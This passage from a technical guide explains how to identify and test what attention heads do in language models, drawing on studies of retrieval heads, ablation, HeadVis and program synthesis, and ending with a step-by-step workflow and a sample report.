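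This calculation doesn't use the model's output, so a head that switched between positions at random could rate as important. Bouchaffra tested the rating on GPT-2 by removing the lowest-rated 20% of heads. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 when the same share of heads was removed at random. When 12% or less were removed, random choices sometimes did better. The rating is therefore somewhat useful for pruning GPT-2, but this test doesn't establish that TinyLlama depends most on layers 8–16.

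### Which heads sit at which depth

These studies give a rough idea of where to start looking. Layers count from 0 in the Mistral row.

| Kind of head | Model | Depth | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction on exact repeats | Claude Haiku 3.5 | Often early layers; looser matching in the middle | Luger and colleagues |
| Copying from an earlier occurrence | Mistral-7B | Layers 15–22 of 0–31 | Oskin |
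| Returning to an image | Three vision-language models | Mostly the middle third | Kang and colleagues |
| Retrieval between two copies of a passage | Two Qwen3-30B-A3B models | Almost only the second half | Zhou and colleagues |
| High "importance" by entropy | TinyLlama | Layers 8–16 of 22 | Bouchaffra |

None of them singles out the final layer. The general pattern has exceptions; for example, one of the retrieval heads that Zhou and colleagues use as an illustration is in layer 2.

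Zhou and colleagues also have evidence that their high-scoring heads account for most of the model's use of distant tokens. They let about 15% of heads keep access to the whole text and limited the rest to the first four tokens and the latest 8,192. After brief further training, the model averaged 85.5 on a set of tests with 64,000-token inputs, compared with 86.2 for the original. When only 10% of heads kept full access, its score on a set of maths problems fell from 88.2 to 79.3. The further training may have helped the model adapt, so the result doesn't show that the other heads made no use of distant tokens before it.

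A label such as "retrieval head" describes only part of what most heads do. Oskin sorted the attention of Mistral's heads into twelve operations, such as reading the previous token or reading distant content. The median head's largest operation accounted for only 23% of its attention outside sinks, and just one of the 1,024 heads came close to performing a single operation.

### Retrieval heads change from token to token

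Most lists of retrieval heads come from averages over many texts. Lin and colleagues instead recorded which heads scored 1 at each generated token. To compare the sets for two tokens, they divided the number of heads in both sets by the number in at least one. If one token has heads A, B and C and the next has B, C and D, the overlap is 2/4 = 0.5.

| Model | Mean number of active heads per token | Heads active at least once | Overlap between neighbouring tokens |
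|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0 | 238 of 1,024 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.7 | 149 of 672 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.2 | 415 of 1,152 | 0.37 |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.2 | 172 of 1,600 | 0.50 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.1 | 176 of 768 | 0.51 |

Some of this turnover comes from how heads are scored. If a head's weight on the planted word falls from just above its sink weight to just below it, the head drops out of the set even though its behaviour has hardly changed.

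The active heads in Llama-3.1-8B change from one token to the next, but mostly within about a tenth of the model's heads. Lin and colleagues argue that the changing heads don't belong to a somewhat larger fixed group. They found that the active heads had an overlap of 0.35 with the 20 heads that score highest on average, but only 0.12 with the top 100. A larger fixed group would also produce this fall. With 13 active heads on average, the overlap with a set of 100 can't average more than 0.13, even if the set includes every active head, so an overlap of 0.12 means that the top 100 contain nearly all the active heads.

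This helps reconcile the result with that of Zhou and colleagues, who found that each head's retrieval score stayed much the same across documents and that one long text was enough to measure it. Their score averages over a whole passage, so it can stay steady even if a head is active for one word and inactive for the next.

To test whether the active heads matter, Lin and colleagues let the model generate a token, masked the heads that had scored 1, and generated the token again. This lowered accuracy much more than masking the same average number of heads from the fixed list or at random. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 1.0 to 0.0 as the number of masked heads rose to 20. The comparison favours the active heads, because a head can only join that set by attending to the token the model generates. Even so, it shows that a list of retrieval heads based on averages can leave out heads the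 model relies on for a particular word.

The best heads to inspect depend on the token being examined. If an answer is "14 March", the best head for "14" may have an unremarkable row in the heatmap when the model generates "March".

### Layers that cannot show a long-range link

Many newer models save computation by limiting attention in some of their layers. In a sliding-window layer, each position can attend to only a fixed number of recent tokens, and older tokens get a weight of exactly 0. Linear-attention layers, such as those in Qwen3.5, keep a running summary of the text and have no attention map to plot. Only the heatmaps of full-attention layers have a usable cell for every earlier token.

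Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers. Layers 5, 11, 17 and 23 (counting from 0) use full attention, and the other 22 reach back no more than 512 tokens. The final layer is one of those 22, so on a 2,000-token prompt its heatmap can't link the last position to the opening sentence, even if the answer depends on that sentence.

Content can travel a long way through short-range layers. With a window of 512 tokens, three consecutive layers can carry it forward about 1,500 tokens, although none of their attention maps shows a link that long. Attention knockout on the full-attention layers alone would miss this route.

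Other designs limit attention in different places. DeepSeek Sparse Attention, as Zhou and colleagues describe it, uses a small learned indexer to select tokens before the attention step. A distant token can have a large weight in any such layer, but a blank cell may only mean that the indexer left that token out. In the model that Zhou and colleagues converted, the limit applies to individual heads, so one head may attend to the whole text while another in the same layer attends only to recent tokens.

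These layouts differ between models, and sometimes between sizes of the same model. In the Transformers library, many mixed models have a `layer_types` list in their configuration that gives the kind of attention in each layer.

### Why one sentence is not enough

Luger and colleagues built HeadVis, a tool that shows what a head does across many texts. A user can plot all heads by a measure such as the induction score, open one with an extreme value, and browse the texts where it attends most strongly. Several heads did more than their names suggested.

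One was a "line width" head in an early layer of Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had found that it helps the model to keep track of how long the current line is, by attending from one line break to the previous one. On a broader set of texts, it also did two unrelated things:

- The tokenizer splits years such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".
- The tokenizer splits long words such as "interpretability" into pieces, and the head attends from "ability" to "interpret".

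This head would probably look like a year head on a sentence about 1776 and like a word-joining head on a sentence about interpretability. To check that the three behaviours were separate inside the model, Luger and colleagues plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs for the cells with the largest outputs. Each plot had three distinct clusters.

Even this relatively simple head had a limit that wasn't visible in the maps. Luger and colleagues put different years into the same prompt and found that the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Their feature analysis had also suggested that the behaviour covered every year up to 1999.

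Another head was called "answer selection" because it attends to the correct option in multiple-choice questions. None of the texts where it attended most strongly contained such a question. It also attended to the relevant label in sentiment tasks and, in dialogues, to content the model was about to repeat. Luger and colleagues think these may all be one general behaviour, finding content that earlier layers have marked as relevant. They aren't sure, partly because they don't yet have a description precise enough to test on new texts.

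Altering the input can suggest a hypothesis about a puzzling map, as it did for the head behind the "Ivory" example. In a text about basketball, the head attended from "Knicks" to the player Jason Kidd, but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for. Luger and colleagues wrote sentences in which one item didn't belong, and the head attended from "Madrid" to Messi instead of Modrić, who played for Real Madrid. That led them to test the 185 sentences about cities, and in 98% of them the head attended most from the country to the foreign city.

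The head's query and key matrices supported the idea. Luger and colleagues compared countries' queries with cities' keys using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. The similarity averaged −0.47 between a country and its own cities and 0.01 between a country and foreign cities. In the residual stream, before the matrices were applied, a country and its own cities had a similarity of 0.17, so the head reverses the sign.

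But when Luger and colleagues went back to ordinary texts, many examples didn't fit. Some mentioned no places, and others mentioned places from only one region. The 98% is strong evidence about how the head handles sentences of that form, but weak evidence about what it usually does.

### Choosing by measured effect

The most direct way to choose heads is to change each one and see how the output changes. This can separate heads that pattern scores don't distinguish. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) studies how models link a word to something described earlier as part of the environment. "Gather" heads bring content to the token for that thing, and "aggregate" heads carry content from there to the position that predicts the word. To count a head as either type, the researchers required at least 30% of its saliency, an estimate of influence, to follow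 the corresponding route. Zeroing the aggregate heads made the word significantly harder for the model to predict than zeroing control heads did, but zeroing the gather heads had no such effect.

Ablating heads with similar attention patterns can have opposite effects in different models. Tran's *Attention-Head Binding as a Term-Conditioned Mechanistic Marker of Accessibility Concept Emergence* scores heads by how strongly they tie together the parts of technical terms such as "screen reader". Ablating the high-scoring heads lowered accuracy by 16.7 points in a model with 160 million parameters but raised it by 33.3 points in one with 2.8 billion. Attention maps alone would not reveal this difference, even if both models showed the same pattern.

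Size may not fully explain the difference. Ablation had almost no effect in OLMo and Qwen models, where accuracy was already near its ceiling. Tran also tested five copies of GPT-2 small that differed only in their random starting values, and one behaved differently from the rest. The two main figures equal one sixth and one third, which suggests they come from a small number of test items, so the reversal is more informative than its exact size.

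The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the head's normal attention. In two layers of Mistral-7B, Oskin took the weight that a head put on sinks and spread it evenly over the most recent 64 tokens. This harmed the model more than removing the head's output, much as blocking a do-nothing sink harmed the vision models. Backup heads, by contrast, can make an important head seem unnecessary.

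### Replacing a head with a program

Someone who knows where a head attends should be able to write a rule that reproduces its attention map. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) turned this into a test in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*. They gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of a head's largest attention weights on simple children's stories and had it write a Python program that predicts the head's map from the text alone. They did this for all 1,664 heads in BERT base, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

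A program's score is the sum of the smaller of the real and predicted weights in each cell, divided by the sum of the larger ones. The invented row for "sat" had weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. A program for "attend to the previous token" predicts 0, 1 and 0. The smaller weights add up to 0.67 and the larger ones to 1.33, which gives a score of 0.50.

The best program for each head scored an average of 69% in GPT-2, 74% in TinyLlama and 79% in the Llama model. BERT's heads were harder to describe. For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads, the best program was written for a different head, so the programs work better as a shared set of patterns than as descriptions of individual heads.

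Attention sinks make high scores easier to get. If a head puts 0.95 of its attention on the first token, a program that always predicts 1 for that token scores 0.95/1.05, or about 90%. The program doesn't predict where the remaining 0.05 goes, and that part may account for the head's entire effect on the output.

Hayes and colleagues therefore put the programs into the models in place of the real attention weights, starting with the heads that had the best scores. Replacing 25% of heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average. They compared this with two controls:

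- When each head got a program for the wrong kind of pattern, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads.
- When they set the heads' contributions to zero, GPT-2 and the Llama model did worse than with the programs at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had gone.

The TinyLlama result suggests that the easiest heads to describe were largely attention sinks that the model didn't need. In GPT-2, too, deleting heads preserved performance on multiple-choice tests about as well as replacing them with programs, until roughly half the heads had been removed or replaced. The evidence for a description is strongest when replacing heads with the program preserves the model's performance and deleting the same heads does not.

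The test covers only where a head attends. It leaves the original value and output matrices in place, so a correct program for head 11.10 would reproduce the head's attention to "Mary" without showing that the head lowers that token's score.

### From a question to a tested map

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) shows a good order in which to work. The researchers were looking for heads that turn tokens into abstract symbols. They first replaced the output of all heads in a layer at once, which pointed to layer 1 and to one position in the prompt. They then replaced single heads at that position and identified three candidates. They looked at the attention patterns only after that, to check whether these fitted the expected role.

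The same order works for an everyday question. Suppose a long memo says a review is on Tuesday, and a model with 32 layers of 32 heads each correctly answers "Tuesday".

1. Turn the question into a measurement. Here it could be the logit of "Tuesday" minus the logit of "Friday", at the position that predicts the answer. Prepare a second memo that differs only in saying "Friday".

2. Find candidate layers. Run both memos, then copy one layer's attention output at the answer position from the "Friday" run into the "Tuesday" run, and record how far the measurement falls. This takes 32 runs. If no layer has much effect, the day may have reached the answer through other positions, so repeat the step at the tokens just before it.

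3. Find candidate heads. Testing every head in the three strongest layers takes another 96 runs, instead of 1,024 for the whole model. The shortcut can miss heads in the same layer that work against each other, as 10.0 and 10.7 do in GPT-2 small. In a small model, it is safer to test every head.

4. Open the maps of those heads and read the row for the answer position. Check the weight on the sink and the length of each contribution, then write down what the head seems to do in a form that could turn out to be wrong, such as "it attends to the day on which the event takes place".

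5. Alter the inputs. Change the day, move the sentence, describe the event in other words, and add a second event on another day. A head that attends to every weekday will fail the last test. Then look at the head's strongest attention in a few hundred ordinary texts, which may reveal other behaviours.

6. Ablate the heads on memos that played no part in choosing them. Replace their outputs with averages from similar memos, first one head at a time and then all together. Do the same with random heads from the same layers. If removing a head has little effect, hold the later heads fixed, as in path patching, to see whether backup heads are making up for it.

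Keeping separate memos for the last step matters because the best of 1,024 heads will look good partly by luck. Oskin's split of the novels into two halves served the same purpose.

A report on the result should give the number of heads tested, the rule for choosing among them, the size and direction of the effect, and the cases that didn't fit. With invented numbers, it could read like this:

> **How we chose head 17.4.** We measured the gap between the logits of the correct day and a wrong day in 200 memos. On 100 of them, we tested each of the 1,024 heads by replacing its output with its output from a memo with the wrong day, and kept the five heads with the largest effects. On the other 100, replacing these five heads' outputs with their averages reduced this gap from 4.1 to 1.3. Doing the same to five random heads from the same layers reduced it to 3.9 (mean of 20 draws). Of the five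 heads we kept, 17.4 had the largest effect. Excluding the first token, its largest attention weight was on the correct day in 83 of the 100 memos and on a different weekday in 11. The head also attends to prices in ordinary text, but we did not test what it does there.
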